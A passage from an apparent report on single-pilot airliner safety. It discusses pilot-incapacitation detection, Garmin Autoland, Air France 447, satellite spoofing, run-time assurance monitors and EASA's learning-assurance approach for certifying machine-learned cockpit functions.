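| Monitoring of control inputs | Long inactivity, nonsensical commands | A collapse when no input is due | A quiet cruise |
| Periodic response check | Unconsciousness | Reflex responses, anything between checks | A pilot who is busy |
| Visit from the cabin crew | Obvious collapse or sleep | Subtle illness, anything between visits | Few |

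Cameras are the least intrusive way to monitor the pilot's body. A common measure of drowsiness is the percentage of time the eyelids are closed. This requires a clear view of the eyes, so a camera that works well in a laboratory may fail when the pilot puts on sunglasses or looks over one shoulder. Several cameras would help when the pilot's head is turned.

Sensors worn on the body measure more but are less practical. Chest electrodes record the heart most accurately, though muscle movement, even from talking, disturbs the signal. Some brain-monitoring caps have 64 or more electrodes, which technicians attach with gel. Simpler versions fit into headphones, which pilots already wear. Hospitals monitor anaesthetised patients with electrodes on the forehead, but that method wasn't designed to detect sudden unconsciousness in a working person.

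With all these sensors, a sensitive setting detects incapacitation sooner but gives many false warnings. If the setting is strict enough to give few, a pilot may have to be asleep or dead for several minutes before the program can reliably report it, according to Rutten, Roelen and colleagues.

#### What the pilot does with the controls

Some airliners already monitor pilots' inputs. Boeing's Crew Alertness Monitor registers when a pilot last used the autopilot panel, the displays, the flight computer or the microphone. If too much time passes, it displays the message "PILOT RESPONSE", but not below 20,000 feet, during a climb or with the flaps out. Those restrictions suit a device meant to keep two pilots awake in the cruise, but they exclude the phases in which a single pilot's collapse would need the fastest response.

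Airbus worked on a similar device in the early 2000s. A study of it with 28 pilots on 28 flights found that inputs alone were not enough to detect fatigue reliably, and that the device might also need to measure eye movements.

A timer that restarts at every input could also have missed the co-pilot's seizure on the Lufthansa flight, because the co-pilot pressed a switch and turned a knob during it and opened the door ten minutes later. A better monitor would check whether the inputs made sense. It makes no sense to switch off a working flight-control computer in smooth cruise flight or to apply heavy rudder at 35,000 feet. Researchers have proposed machine-learned systems that compare a pilot's inputs with the aircraft's situation, but as of 2024 nobody had put one into practical use.

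#### Asking for a response

Trains have long had a "dead man's switch", which the driver must operate regularly to stop the brakes coming on. A cockpit version could require the pilot to press a button every few minutes. If the checks are evenly spaced, the average delay between incapacitation and the next check is half the interval. To match the human average of 90 seconds, the pilot would have to press the button every three minutes, or 40 times in a two-hour cruise. Visits by cabin crew every 15 minutes would give an average delay of seven and a half minutes, but most cargo flights have no cabin crew.

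Train drivers sometimes respond to frequent alertness checks without thinking, and some have developed muscle and joint problems from the repeated movement. An incapacitated driver's body can also keep a dead-man's switch pressed, as happened with a foot pedal in the 2003 accident at Waterfall, Australia.

Conversation may be a better way to detect incapacitation than asking the pilot to press a button. Pilots already learn to suspect incapacitation when a colleague fails to respond properly to two remarks, or to one remark about a serious deviation from the flight path. A virtual copilot that can talk could apply the same rule. It could also ask a question that needs some thought, so that a slurred or confused answer would be evidence too. However, Simons and colleagues regard methods of replacing a human colleague's judgement of the pilot's behaviour as still experimental.

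Lack of oxygen is an important danger that the aircraft can detect without monitoring the pilot. A pressure sensor can detect that the cabin air has become too thin well before a camera could detect the effect on the pilot. This is especially useful because people short of oxygen often feel fine.

#### No complete system yet

Rutten, Roelen and colleagues found that no single instrument could detect every kind of incapacitation and concluded that aircraft would need a combination of instruments. Simons and colleagues found that the sensors and algorithms were either missing or too unreliable. The two findings are not independent, because Ries Simons worked on both publications.

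Privacy law may rule out some combinations. EU data protection rules and national laws on medical confidentiality restrict the use of a person's medical data. According to the 2024 report, these laws, or pilots' refusal, could prevent medical monitoring in the cockpit. Pilots have a strong reason to refuse, since they could lose their licence over a record of an irregular heartbeat. The aircraft could process the data on board and delete them after an uneventful flight. But investigators would want the data after a takeover, and engineers would need a lot of data to develop the monitor.

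### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that a very accurate monitor checks the pilot once a minute and that:

- real collapses happen once in a million flight hours;
- the monitor detects 999 out of 1,000 of them;
- it wrongly reports a collapse in one check out of a million.

A million hours contain 60 million checks, so there would be 60 false alarms for every real collapse, and about 98% of alarms would be false.

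One remedy is to ask the pilot to press a button before the aircraft takes over. Suppose a healthy pilot fails to press it in time in 1 of every 100 alarms, and an incapacitated pilot presses it by reflex in 1 of every 50.

| Per million flight hours | Monitor alone | Monitor and response check |
|---|---|---|
| False takeovers | 60 | 0.6 |
| Correct takeovers | About 1 | About 1 |
| Share of takeovers that are false | 98% | 38% |
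| Collapses missed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 48 |

The response check removes almost all the false takeovers, but it also makes the system miss about 20 times as many real collapses. With a harder question, fewer incapacitated pilots would answer by reflex, but more healthy pilots would fail to answer in time. All of these accuracy figures are invented. EASA's researchers reported no measured rates for cameras or wearable sensors in airline cockpits, so nobody outside the manufacturers can say whether a real system would do better or worse.

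False alarms also occur at random in the example, but in practice they would probably cluster in emergencies. A pilot struggling with a failed engine has a racing heart, stares at one instrument and may ignore a request to press a button. A monitor can classify these signs as illness, which could lead the system to take the controls away at the worst time.

Drowsiness, by contrast, is common, so most alarms for it could be correct. In the survey, about once every 172 flight hours, a pilot suspected a colleague was fatigued and asked if they were fit to fly. The right response to an alarm would usually be to wake the pilot, and to divert only if that failed.

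### From takeover to landing

Small aircraft already have a system that covers almost the whole chain. Garmin, an American maker of cockpit equipment, introduced Autoland in 2019, and the FAA first certified aircraft with it in 2020. According to King Air Magazine, more than 1,700 aircraft now have it, all of them small jets or propeller aircraft. It works like this:

1. A passenger or pilot presses a button, or the system activates itself after a long period without pilot input or when the cabin air becomes too thin.
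2. It chooses a runway within range, taking account of weather, terrain and fuel.
3. It transmits an emergency code and tells controllers its plans in a synthetic voice.
4. It flies the approach, controls the engine power, lands and brakes to a stop.

A pilot who is able to fly can switch it off at any point.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air 200, a twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers when it lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet. The operator's chief executive told CBS Colorado that Autoland activated itself because the cabin air had become too thin (Daleo, *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*). It landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

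Neither pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator's statement, reported by Niles in *Autoland Crew ‘Consciously’ Let System Take Over (Updated With Operator Statement)*, they had put on oxygen masks, stayed alert throughout and decided to leave the system on. Its synthetic voice nevertheless reported a "pilot incapacitation" to air traffic control. The FAA said the pilot had lost communication with controllers (ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025)), which would have made the mistake hard to correct. The landing was successful, and the false report did no known harm.

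One successful emergency landing is almost no evidence of reliability. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Garmin can count its test flights towards its own evidence, but they involved aircraft much smaller than an airliner.

### What an airliner would need

In January 2023 Airbus presented DragonFly, a research project that tested some of the same steps on a large aircraft, an A350-1000. The trials covered automatic diversion from the cruise, automatic landing and help with taxiing. The system was designed to choose a diversion airport based on weather, terrain and restricted airspace, and to communicate with air traffic control and the airline. Because test pilots were aboard, the trials could show that the functions worked without having to show that they would be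 safe if nobody could take over.

Many airliners can already land automatically in fog, but the certified function covers only the last few minutes of the flight. The two pilots still choose the airport, set up the approach, lower the flaps and landing gear, and watch for faults. If the only pilot collapsed in mid-cruise, the aircraft would have to do all of this itself to land.

Autoland had an easier safety case because it takes over when there is no other pilot. If the only pilot of a small aircraft dies, the passengers will almost certainly crash without it, so a system that failed one time in 20 would still save most of them. An airliner today has a second pilot who can take over. An automatic system that replaces that pilot has to be as reliable, so the requirement is closer to one failure in 1,000.

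Choosing an airport is also harder for an airliner. A King Air can use thousands of runways that are too short or too weak for an A350, and over an ocean the nearest suitable one may be hours away. The recovery system would have to keep working throughout, and respond to collision warnings, loss of cabin pressure and fire without help. An engine fire is particularly difficult because the response includes shutting down an engine, and shutting down the wrong one could destroy the aircraft.

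### When may a machine overrule the pilot?

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He deliberately flew the Airbus A320 into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Incapacitation detectors would have been little help, because the co-pilot was conscious and breathing, could have pressed any button on request, and gave the autopilot a clear command.

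Three days later, EASA (2015) recommended that airlines keep at least two people in the cockpit at all times, including one qualified pilot. In 2016 it let each airline decide based on a risk assessment. Lufthansa had required a second person for a time but dropped the rule after deciding that it did not make flights safer, which is why the A321's co-pilot was alone. EASA has since gone back to recommending two people, citing the incapacitation of a pilot left alone in its revised bulletin.

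A flight attendant could sit in the cockpit of a single-pilot airliner, but would be away from the cabin for the whole flight. Medical screening offers limited protection. Rutten, Roelen and colleagues say aviation doctors miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licence.

A machine could guard against a deliberate crash only if the pilot could not switch it off. Some fighters, including the F-16, have a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The system reacts only to the flight path, so it does not have to judge the pilot's health or motives. But airliners cannot manoeuvre as sharply, so a similar system would have to act earlier, when a healthy pilot might still be about to correct the problem. It would also have to allow landings, and a faulty sensor could make it pull up when there was no danger.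 Pilots would need a way to disable it if that happened, and a pilot who wanted to crash could disable it the same way.

Incapacitation presents a similar dilemma. If the pilot can easily cancel a takeover by the virtual copilot, so can a pilot who is confused or short of oxygen, but if the pilot cannot cancel it, every false alarm removes a healthy pilot from the controls. The A321's autopilot had the first problem. It disconnects when the pedals are pushed hard so that a pilot can take over quickly, and it could not distinguish a deliberate push from one caused by a seizure.

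The best compromise probably depends on how much time there is and how easily the pilot could reverse the machine's action. In the cruise, the aircraft could hold its course, sound an alarm and wait for a reply. If none came, it could begin a diversion that the pilot could cancel by a deliberate action, such as entering a displayed number. Ignoring the pilot's controls altogether would need stronger evidence, such as dangerous inputs from a pilot who had not responded to repeated questions. After a loss of cabin pressure, the aircraft could continue an emergency descent until the air was breathable, whatever the pilot entered.

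There is no time to check whether the pilot is incapacitated when the aircraft is near the ground. If the virtual copilot started to climb away while a healthy pilot was trying to land, the two could work against each other a few feet above the runway. Near the ground, it would be safer for the virtual copilot to limit only clearly dangerous movements of the aircraft than to take over on suspicion of illness.

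The rate of false takeovers determines how safe each one must be. At 60 per million flight hours, as in the example with the monitor alone, no more than one in 60,000 could end in an accident if false takeovers are to cause no more than one accident per billion flight hours. With the response check, the limit would be one in 600. A false takeover in the cruise might cause only an unnecessary diversion and some disruption to other flights, but a few of those would be enough to make pilots distrust the system.

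### An aircraft that can fly itself

In their 2025 report on single-pilot operations, Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that because the pilot could become incapacitated at any point, the aircraft must be able to complete or abandon a take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land. In practice, they write, it "must be capable of autonomous flight". The pilot would mainly monitor, and would add value by making decisions in unforeseen circumstances. They wrote the report for EASA, which has not adopted it as its own position.

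The argument is hard to avoid unless someone on the ground can reliably take over. It also implies that the aircraft must cope with a pilot's collapse in bad weather, which is far more common than incapacitation. Any condition that the recovery system cannot handle, such as a strong crosswind at every airport within range, would use up the whole allowance of one failure in 1,000 if it occurred on one flight in 1,000.

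An aircraft that can land itself in an emergency may still not be safe enough to fly without a pilot. A system that failed once in 1,000 landings would be a good backup for a pilot who had collapsed. But if 1,000 airliners each used it for four landings a day, it would fail four times a day on average. A healthy pilot therefore still adds a great deal of safety, even in an aircraft that could probably land itself.

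## What happens if the aircraft or the virtual copilot fails?

When something fails on a single-pilot flight, the outcome depends largely on whether the virtual copilot is still working, has stopped, or is wrong without showing any sign of it.

| What fails | Who or what notices | Who acts | What the pilot is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aircraft system, while the virtual copilot works | The aircraft's warning system, the virtual copilot or the pilot | The pilot, while the virtual copilot diagnoses the fault and works through the checklist | Help, but a damaged aircraft |
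| The virtual copilot stops | A simple self-check that sets off a warning | The pilot, alone | A working aircraft, the work of two people and no cross-check |
| The virtual copilot is wrong without showing it | Possibly nobody | The virtual copilot, or a pilot who follows its advice | A false picture of the situation, and a helper that confirms it |

Engineers have good methods for the first two cases, because they can estimate how often parts break and add backups. The third is harder, because a machine-learned function can be wrong even when nothing has broken. Delseny and colleagues trace one kind of error to the training data, which are only a sample of the situations the function will operate in.

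One fault can also cause all three kinds of failure. A blocked speed sensor is an aircraft failure, and its bad data may stop the virtual copilot or lead it to give bad advice.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic at night, at 35,000 feet, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had left the cockpit at about 2:02, and two copilots were at the controls. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigators, describes what followed.

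At 2:10:05 the speed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure to give the airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to "alternate law", a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The pilot flying then raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the first wrong reading but could not save the flight. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing all 228 people aboard.

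The A330 has three Pitot probes so that it can lose one safely. But the same ice could block all three, and according to the Flight Safety Foundation, the ice made the various sources of air data unreliable.

The original fault was minor. The wings, engines and controls worked, and the speed readings recovered within about a minute. When airspeed readings are unreliable, the procedure is for pilots to ignore them and set a nose angle and engine power known to give a safe speed at that weight and altitude. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot called for this procedure, and neither had training in flying the jet by hand at high altitude. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was outside its flight envelope, the range of conditions in which it can fly safely.

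The alerts made the problem harder to understand. The cockpit displayed messages about the systems that had dropped out, but none identified bad airspeed data as the cause. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, because the computers discarded data from the sensors that triggered it whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measured speed rose and the warning started again.

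Having two pilots did not save the flight, and neither did the captain's return. BEA found that the pilot monitoring noticed the deviation from the flight path late, and that the pilot flying did not correct it enough. This weak cross-check shows that a second pilot is not a guarantee of safety. The accident also exposed problems with the automation, which handed control to unprepared pilots and gave them confusing information.

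### The same failure with one pilot

Suppose a single-pilot airliner flies into the same ice. The pilot has been watching the autopilot alone for three hours when it disconnects with a loud alarm. The pilot is startled at first, which is a brief reflex. Surprise lasts longer, because the pilot has to work out why the aircraft isn't behaving as expected.

In their final eMCO report, Rutten and colleagues say that an unexpected change of speed needs an immediate response, while a change of heading or altitude usually leaves more time. Other effects of the same fault can make it harder to recognise the right procedure. They also expect a lone pilot to need different techniques for dealing with surprise, because a lone pilot cannot use teamwork as a crew can. Their framework lists unreliable air data as a separate scenario, but the final report does not work through it.

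#### The virtual copilot works

A good virtual copilot would check the speed readings against other evidence. If the airspeed appears to fall by 100 knots in a few seconds but the motion sensors show no such deceleration, the airspeed reading is almost certainly wrong. The virtual copilot could announce that the airspeed was unreliable and display the nose angle and power to hold. If it had enough authority over the controls, it could hold them itself while the pilot recovered from the surprise. None of this needs machine learning, and some airliners already calculate a backup speed from other sensors.

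The virtual copilot would have addressed much of what went wrong on Air France 447 by naming the fault, starting the right procedure and pointing out the climb at once. One pilot with this help might well have done better than the two copilots did.

Advice alone might not have been enough on Air France 447, since the crew did not respond effectively to 54 seconds of correct stall warnings. Proxima, EASA's imaginary copilot, would monitor the flight path and "intervene where appropriate" (EASA, quoted in AIN, 2024). Intervening on that flight would have meant lowering the nose while a pilot was pulling it up. The pilot can override Proxima, so a pilot who was sure it was wrong could still have stalled the aircraft.

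#### The virtual copilot stops

The ice could also disable the virtual copilot. Every machine-learned function has an operational design domain, the conditions under which it is designed and approved to work. If those conditions include valid airspeed data, a conservative design would shut the function down when ice made the data invalid, just when the pilot needed it.

The pilot would then have to fly by hand in the dark, diagnose the fault, find the checklist and talk to controllers, with nobody to point out that the nose was too high. This is worse than on Air France 447, where a colleague eventually noticed. The pilot could still land safely, as lone pilots in NASA's Boeing 737 simulator trial did after failures that included unreliable airspeed, but people in a simulator trial expect something to go wrong.

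#### The virtual copilot is wrong

Suppose ice makes two of the three airspeed probes read too high in the same way. A computer that uses the majority reading will reject the one correct probe. The virtual copilot then advises the pilot to reduce power. The pilot's display shows the same false speed, so the advice looks sensible. The pilot follows it, and the aircraft slows towards a stall.

When the stall warning sounds, it contradicts both the display and the virtual copilot. The pilot has seconds to decide which to believe, and may never have seen the virtual copilot make a mistake. EASA expects that people will follow incorrect AI output more often as systems move from giving advice to making decisions.

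### False satellite-navigation signals

Ice usually makes the readings jump or disagree, but false satellite signals may give no sign of a fault. A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of very weak radio signals. Jamming drowns out these signals, so the receiver can no longer calculate its position and the pilot normally gets a warning. Spoofing replaces them with imitations, so the receiver calculates a false position and may not warn the pilot.

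Rutten and colleagues use spoofing as an example of the hardest failures to detect, which cause no alert and produce data within the normal range. Noticing them depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness, which is a weak defence if the pilot is bored and alone.

A virtual copilot that used the same receiver would also get the false position. The map, the planned route and the list of airports within range would all be based on it. A second human pilot would see the same map, but might notice that it didn't match a radio beacon or the view outside.

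The obvious remedy is to compare the satellite position with inertial navigation, which uses no outside signals. This easily catches a sudden jump of 50 miles, but a slow change is harder to detect because inertial systems drift. If the monitor has to tolerate a drift of two nautical miles an hour, a false signal that shifts the position by one and a half miles an hour will not set off an alarm. After two hours, the aircraft could be three miles from where its display shows it. An error of that size could be fatal in cloud near mountains, though it hardly matters over an ocean. Many airliners also use satellite data to correct the inertial position, so the false signal can affect both positions being compared unless the designer keeps an uncorrected inertial position.

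Ground radio beacons and controllers' radar provide other checks where they are available, but a manufacturer cannot supply these on its own. In their SiPO report, Rutten and colleagues say that making navigation more resilient may require infrastructure changes and government decisions, possibly at international level.

Spoofing, or broadcasting false navigation signals, would also make the automatic landing after a pilot's collapse unsafe if the recovery system depended on satellite navigation. The system would need another way to find the runway, such as the radio beams that guide aircraft to most large airports.

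### How designers can limit the damage

#### Different sensors and different software

Three identical airspeed probes protect against one breaking, but not against weather that blocks all three. Dissimilar sensors measure the same thing in different ways, so a single cause is less likely to affect them all. For example, an aircraft can measure airspeed with both pressure probes and a laser that measures the movement of the air. Designers can apply the same idea to software by having separate teams write two versions of a program.

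Having two teams develop separate systems does not protect against errors in a specification they share. If the two systems disagree, there is also no majority to decide between them. The safest response may be to tell the pilot that neither is reliable, but that gives a lone pilot more work.

#### A simple monitor for a complicated function

Engineers can also put a simple, thoroughly checked program in charge of a complicated one. This is called run-time assurance, and it works as follows:

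1. The machine-learned function proposes an action, such as a new altitude.
2. A conventional program compares the proposal with fixed limits, such as the height of the terrain.
3. If the proposal is within the limits, the aircraft carries it out.
4. If it isn't, the monitor blocks it and switches to a conventional backup.

Issue 2 of EASA's *Concept Paper* lists this arrangement as one way to reduce the risk that remains when developers cannot fully explain or verify a learned function. EASA still requires a complete safety assessment, and says the monitor may have to be independent of the function it checks. The arrangement is especially important because EASA initially excludes machine learning from software that must meet the two strictest development levels, typically software whose errors could have catastrophic or hazardous effects. A virtual copilot would therefore need conventional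 software for its most critical jobs. EASA plans to revisit the exclusion as it gains experience.

Run-time assurance works well when engineers can define what the machine must never do. A monitor can reject an altitude below a mountain top or a runway that is too short. It cannot easily detect that a legal, reachable airport is a poor choice because a storm is approaching or a passenger needs a hospital that the town doesn't have. The aircraft uses a machine-learned function largely because simple programs, including the monitor, cannot reliably make such judgements.

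Making a monitor run more reliably does not help with errors that its rules don't cover. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a learned function makes a dangerous proposal once in 10,000 flight hours. A monitor that stopped 999 out of 1,000 of these proposals would reduce the rate to one in 10 million hours, about the limit for a hazardous failure. But if one dangerous proposal in 100 satisfies the monitor's rules, the rate cannot fall below one in a million hours, about ten times the limit, however reliably the monitor catches the rest.

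A strict monitor may block a good but unusual action in an emergency, when unusual actions are most likely to be necessary. Some learned functions can estimate their own uncertainty, and a monitor could use that estimate to decide when to intervene. This helps when the estimate is high in an unfamiliar situation, but not when the function is wrong and the estimate is low.

#### Limits on how the aircraft can fly

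Envelope protection prevents commands from taking the aircraft outside safe limits, whether they come from the pilot or a computer. It doesn't have to judge whether a decision is wise, so it can stop some mistakes that a monitor would miss. It depends on sensors, though. The A330 normally has stall protection, but lost it when its airspeed readings disagreed.

Keeping envelope protection active with bad data could be worse than turning it off. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a related automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Envelope protection also cannot stop an aircraft from flying smoothly and stably to the wrong place.

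#### Losing one function at a time

A virtual copilot can fail gradually. For example, EASA warns that cockpit noise or changes in a stressed pilot's voice could make speech recognition less accurate. The system should monitor how well the conversation is going. If it deteriorates, the system can switch from free conversation to set phrases, and then to screens and buttons. It should announce that it is suspending speech and confirm that the replacement works. EASA says simply muting the system is not acceptable, because the pilot would still need the information.

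The drawback of reduced modes is that the pilot has to understand each one. In the A330's alternate law, for example, the controls still worked, but pulling back too far could now stall the aircraft, and the pilots had to account for that in the middle of an emergency.

### Handing control back to the pilot

A pilot who suddenly has to take over needs to know what has stopped working, what the aircraft is doing and what needs attention first. Rutten and colleagues want aircraft systems to give a pilot returning from rest a summary of how important readings have changed. A single pilot would need a similar summary if the virtual copilot failed. A separate system would have to store it, because a failed virtual copilot could not provide a record of what it had been doing.

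A Level 2B virtual copilot can reassign tasks during the flight. If it fails while lowering the flaps or answering a controller, the pilot may assume that the job is done. EASA warns that people may leave out a task because they think the AI is handling it. A simple display of who is doing what would help, provided it kept working after the virtual copilot failed.

EASA also wants an AI system to diagnose a failure, propose a solution and help the pilot carry it out. That is useful when a radio fails, but unrealistic when the fault is in the part of the system that makes the diagnosis. EASA's guidance also suggests telling users when normal service should resume and where they can seek support, which is more useful in an office than in a cockpit during flight.

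Training can reduce the effects of surprise. In 2014 EASA proposed separate teamwork and workload training for single-pilot flying, including how to handle startle and surprise. According to Rutten and colleagues, the proposed minimum for complex aircraft was 8 hours of initial training, compared with 24 hours for crews of two or more. The pilot of a single-pilot airliner would probably need more than that, because they would have to practise handling the loss of the virtual copilot as well as the loss of an engine.

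Even a well-trained pilot needs time to understand a failure, and the copilots of Air France 447 had less than a minute. A safer design would keep the aircraft steady for several minutes after a failure, so that the pilot could understand it before having to fly.

### An autopilot that keeps working

Airliner autopilots commonly disconnect when their data conflict or they lose power. An autopilot that follows bad data can be dangerous, so disconnecting is reasonable if two pilots are ready to take over. It is much riskier with one pilot, who has to fly by hand and deal with the failure at the same time. If that pilot is incapacitated, nobody is flying the aircraft.

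Rutten and colleagues make eMCO conditional on an autopilot that remains available after a system failure. The case for such an autopilot is stronger in SiPO, because there is no second pilot to call. EASA's Proxima example, in which the autopilot fails on the approach, does not meet this condition.

A manufacturer would have to examine every failure that can disable the autopilot, including conflicting airspeeds and the loss of the main generators. In many of these failures, a basic mode using motion sensors and a backup power supply could keep the wings level and hold a safe nose angle and engine power. On Air France 447, a mode like this would probably have kept the aircraft flying until the airspeed probes cleared.

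Such a mode could only keep the aircraft flying for a limited time. It could not land the aircraft, and a fixed power setting would become wrong if an engine failed or ice built up on the wings. If the pilot also collapsed, the aircraft would need enough working sensors and controls to restore full automatic flight and land.

### If the virtual copilot fails before departure

Airlines use a minimum equipment list to decide whether an aircraft may take off with something broken. The list for a single-pilot airliner would have to be stricter than today's. Small aircraft already have equipment requirements for single-pilot flight. One pilot may fly the HondaJet only if it has a working autopilot and two quick-reference handbooks, one for normal procedures and one for emergencies. On commercial flights, EU rules require a single pilot flying on instruments to have an autopilot that can at least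 hold altitude and heading.

A pilot should not take off alone if the part of the virtual copilot that lands the aircraft after the pilot collapses is broken. Almost every collapse would then cause an accident, whereas the target allows only about one in 1,000. The airline would have to repair the aircraft, replace it or add a second pilot. Adding a pilot works only if the cockpit has a second seat with working controls, which a cockpit designed for one person may not have. Keeping pilots on standby would also reduce the savings from SiPO.

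The rules for departing with a function unavailable could differ between functions. A flight might safely depart without automatic frequency suggestions, but not without the system that detects pilot incapacitation. The emergency functions also need testing before each flight, because they aren't used on normal flights and a fault could go unnoticed for months.

### If it fails in flight

If the virtual copilot fails in flight, a healthy pilot can usually continue without it, but the flight is no longer protected against pilot incapacitation. The added risk depends on how long the aircraft takes to land.

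Suppose that the virtual copilot stops once in 10,000 flight hours and the aircraft then needs three hours to reach an airport. The chance that the pilot collapses in those three hours is about three in a million. Multiplying the two gives the rate of accidents from this combination:

1/10,000 × 3/1,000,000 = 3/10,000,000,000 per flight hour

That is almost a third of the one-in-a-billion target, before counting any mistakes the pilot makes under the extra workload. If the aircraft could land within half an hour, the figure would be a twentieth of the target. Long ocean flights would therefore need a much more reliable virtual copilot, or a second one that could take over.

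The pilot should normally tell air traffic control, avoid unnecessary changes of route and land early at an airport with good weather and a long runway. A rushed approach to a short runway at the nearest airport could be more dangerous than another 20 minutes in the air. A ground operator could help if the aircraft still had a reliable data link. Restarting the virtual copilot might work, but if unusual data caused it to stop, the same data could stop it again.

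The pilot needs to be able to switch off the virtual copilot if it is giving bad advice. EASA suggests this to avoid distraction from wrong outputs. But a single switch would also turn off the system that lands the aircraft if the pilot collapses. The advice and emergency functions should therefore have separate controls and, as far as possible, separate software.

A silent error in a learned function may also affect more than one flight, because every aircraft with the same version probably has it. If investigators found a serious error, regulators might have to withdraw single-pilot approval from the whole fleet until the manufacturer fixed it, and airlines would need a second pilot for every flight at short notice.

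## How can the machine-learning parts be shown to be safe enough?

To show that a machine-learned function is safe enough, a manufacturer needs both evidence about its data, training and testing and a design that limits the harm from its errors. Testing alone cannot rule out very rare errors.

A virtual copilot might well need to find the runway with a camera. If the pilot collapsed while someone was broadcasting false satellite signals, the aircraft could use the camera to check its position on the approach. Daedalean, a Swiss company, built a system of this kind for light aircraft, and Issue 2 of EASA's *Concept Paper* uses it as a worked example. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numerical settings acquired in training, finds the runway's four corners in each picture. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position.

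### How engineers check ordinary avionics software

Developers of conventional airborne software normally follow the DO-178C standard. They start with written requirements, such as "sound a warning if the aircraft is below 500 feet with the landing gear up", and link each one to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. They also check that every line of code serves a requirement, because one that doesn't might do something nobody intended.

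The amount of work depends on how serious the effects of an error could be. Level A software, whose errors could be catastrophic, must meet 71 objectives, while Level D software, whose errors would have minor effects, must meet 26. At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the landing-gear warning, one pair of tests would differ only in the height and another only in the position of the gear.

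Engineers don't assign conventional software a failure rate. A program has no parts that wear out, so any error is there from the start and appears whenever the inputs trigger it. The industry relies on disciplined development to remove such errors, and decades of airline service suggest that this works well.

### Why this fails for a runway recogniser

Nobody can write a complete requirement for recognising a runway, so developers use examples instead. An engineer could specify a long grey rectangle with white markings, but some runways have worn paint, rubber deposits, patches of snow or a motorway alongside. Delseny and colleagues call this problem "specifiability" and list it among seven main challenges for certifying machine learning.

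Tracing each requirement to the code that implements it also fails, because a network may have millions of parameters and no particular one implements the requirement to ignore motorways. Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help either, because a single photograph runs almost all of it and shows almost nothing about how the network will handle other runways.

Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors that learning can introduce: the type of model may be too simple to represent the task, the training examples may be a poor sample of the real world, or the training procedure may produce a mediocre solution when a better one exists. These are not programming mistakes, so even a perfect code review would not find them.

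EASA's approach is learning assurance, the planned activities that give confidence in a learned function by controlling its data, training and verification. It wants evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the function performs well enough and copes with new and difficult inputs.

### Learning assurance, step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down the left side and the matching tests coming up the right. For machine learning, EASA turns the V into a W. The first half of the W covers preparing the data, training the model and checking what it has learned. The second half covers converting the trained model into a form that runs on an aircraft, and checking it again. Conventional methods still apply at the top of the W, where the whole system has to meet its requirements.

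#### Set the limits

Developers first set the conditions of the operational design domain. For the runway recogniser, EASA lists altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and image brightness and contrast. Daedalean limited its system to hard runways in daylight and good visibility.

These limits partly replace the missing link between requirements and code. Investigators may be unable to find the rule behind an output, but they can establish whether the function was working inside its declared limits. The function must also detect whether it is inside them. Daedalean's design disables its guidance when an image differs too much from the training data or when the estimated uncertainty is high.

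Restricting a machine-learning function to narrow operating conditions makes the safety evidence easier to gather but the function less useful. A daylight-only recogniser is a reasonable aid for a private pilot, but it could not help if an airliner's only pilot collapsed at night.

#### Collect the right data

The data have to be complete, covering all the declared conditions, and representative, with conditions appearing in realistic proportions. One way to check completeness is to divide each condition into ranges and count the examples in every combination. With eight conditions and ten ranges each, there are 100 million combinations, so a million pictures would leave at least 99% of them empty.

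EASA asks developers to cover all pairs of conditions when they evaluate the trained model. Eight conditions make 28 pairs, and if each condition is divided into ten ranges, there are 2,800 combinations to cover, which is manageable. But a data set could cover every pair and still contain no picture that combines low sun, a wet runway and an unusual approach angle.

Completeness and representativeness also conflict. If one landing in 200 is on a snowy runway, a representative set of 10,000 landings contains only 50 with snow. A network could fail most of those 50 and still have an excellent average score. Developers therefore need extra examples of snowy landings and separate results for them.

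The EU-funded Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) spent two years looking for practical ways to make such checks. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement of the final report, names the partners as Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. They studied data quality, performance on new data, and robustness. They found that no general test of data completeness exists, so developers must judge each case with several methods, and most cases need extensive work by experts. One method compresses the properties of each example into two or three dimensions and plots the results to show gaps and dense clusters, but an expert still has to decide whether a gap matters.

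The labels need checking as well. People marked the four runway corners in each of Daedalean's pictures, and others checked samples of their work. If the labellers consistently marked the end of the paved surface instead of the start of the runway, the network would learn the mistake and still score well against their labels.

#### Keep the examination secret

Developers divide the data into three sets. They train the network on the first, use the second to compare versions and adjust the training, and keep the third for the final test. The third set must not share examples with the other two.

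Testing a network on pictures it was not trained on is not enough, because two photographs taken a second apart are nearly identical. A network that has seen one approach to a runway may also recognise the runway on the next approach by a nearby hangar. EASA says Daedalean split its data by runway and landing so the final test included runways the network had never seen. A separate group prepared the test set, and nobody labelled it until the test phase.

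If developers study the failures in a test and retrain the network to fix them, they have used the test data for training and may need to collect a new set, which is expensive.

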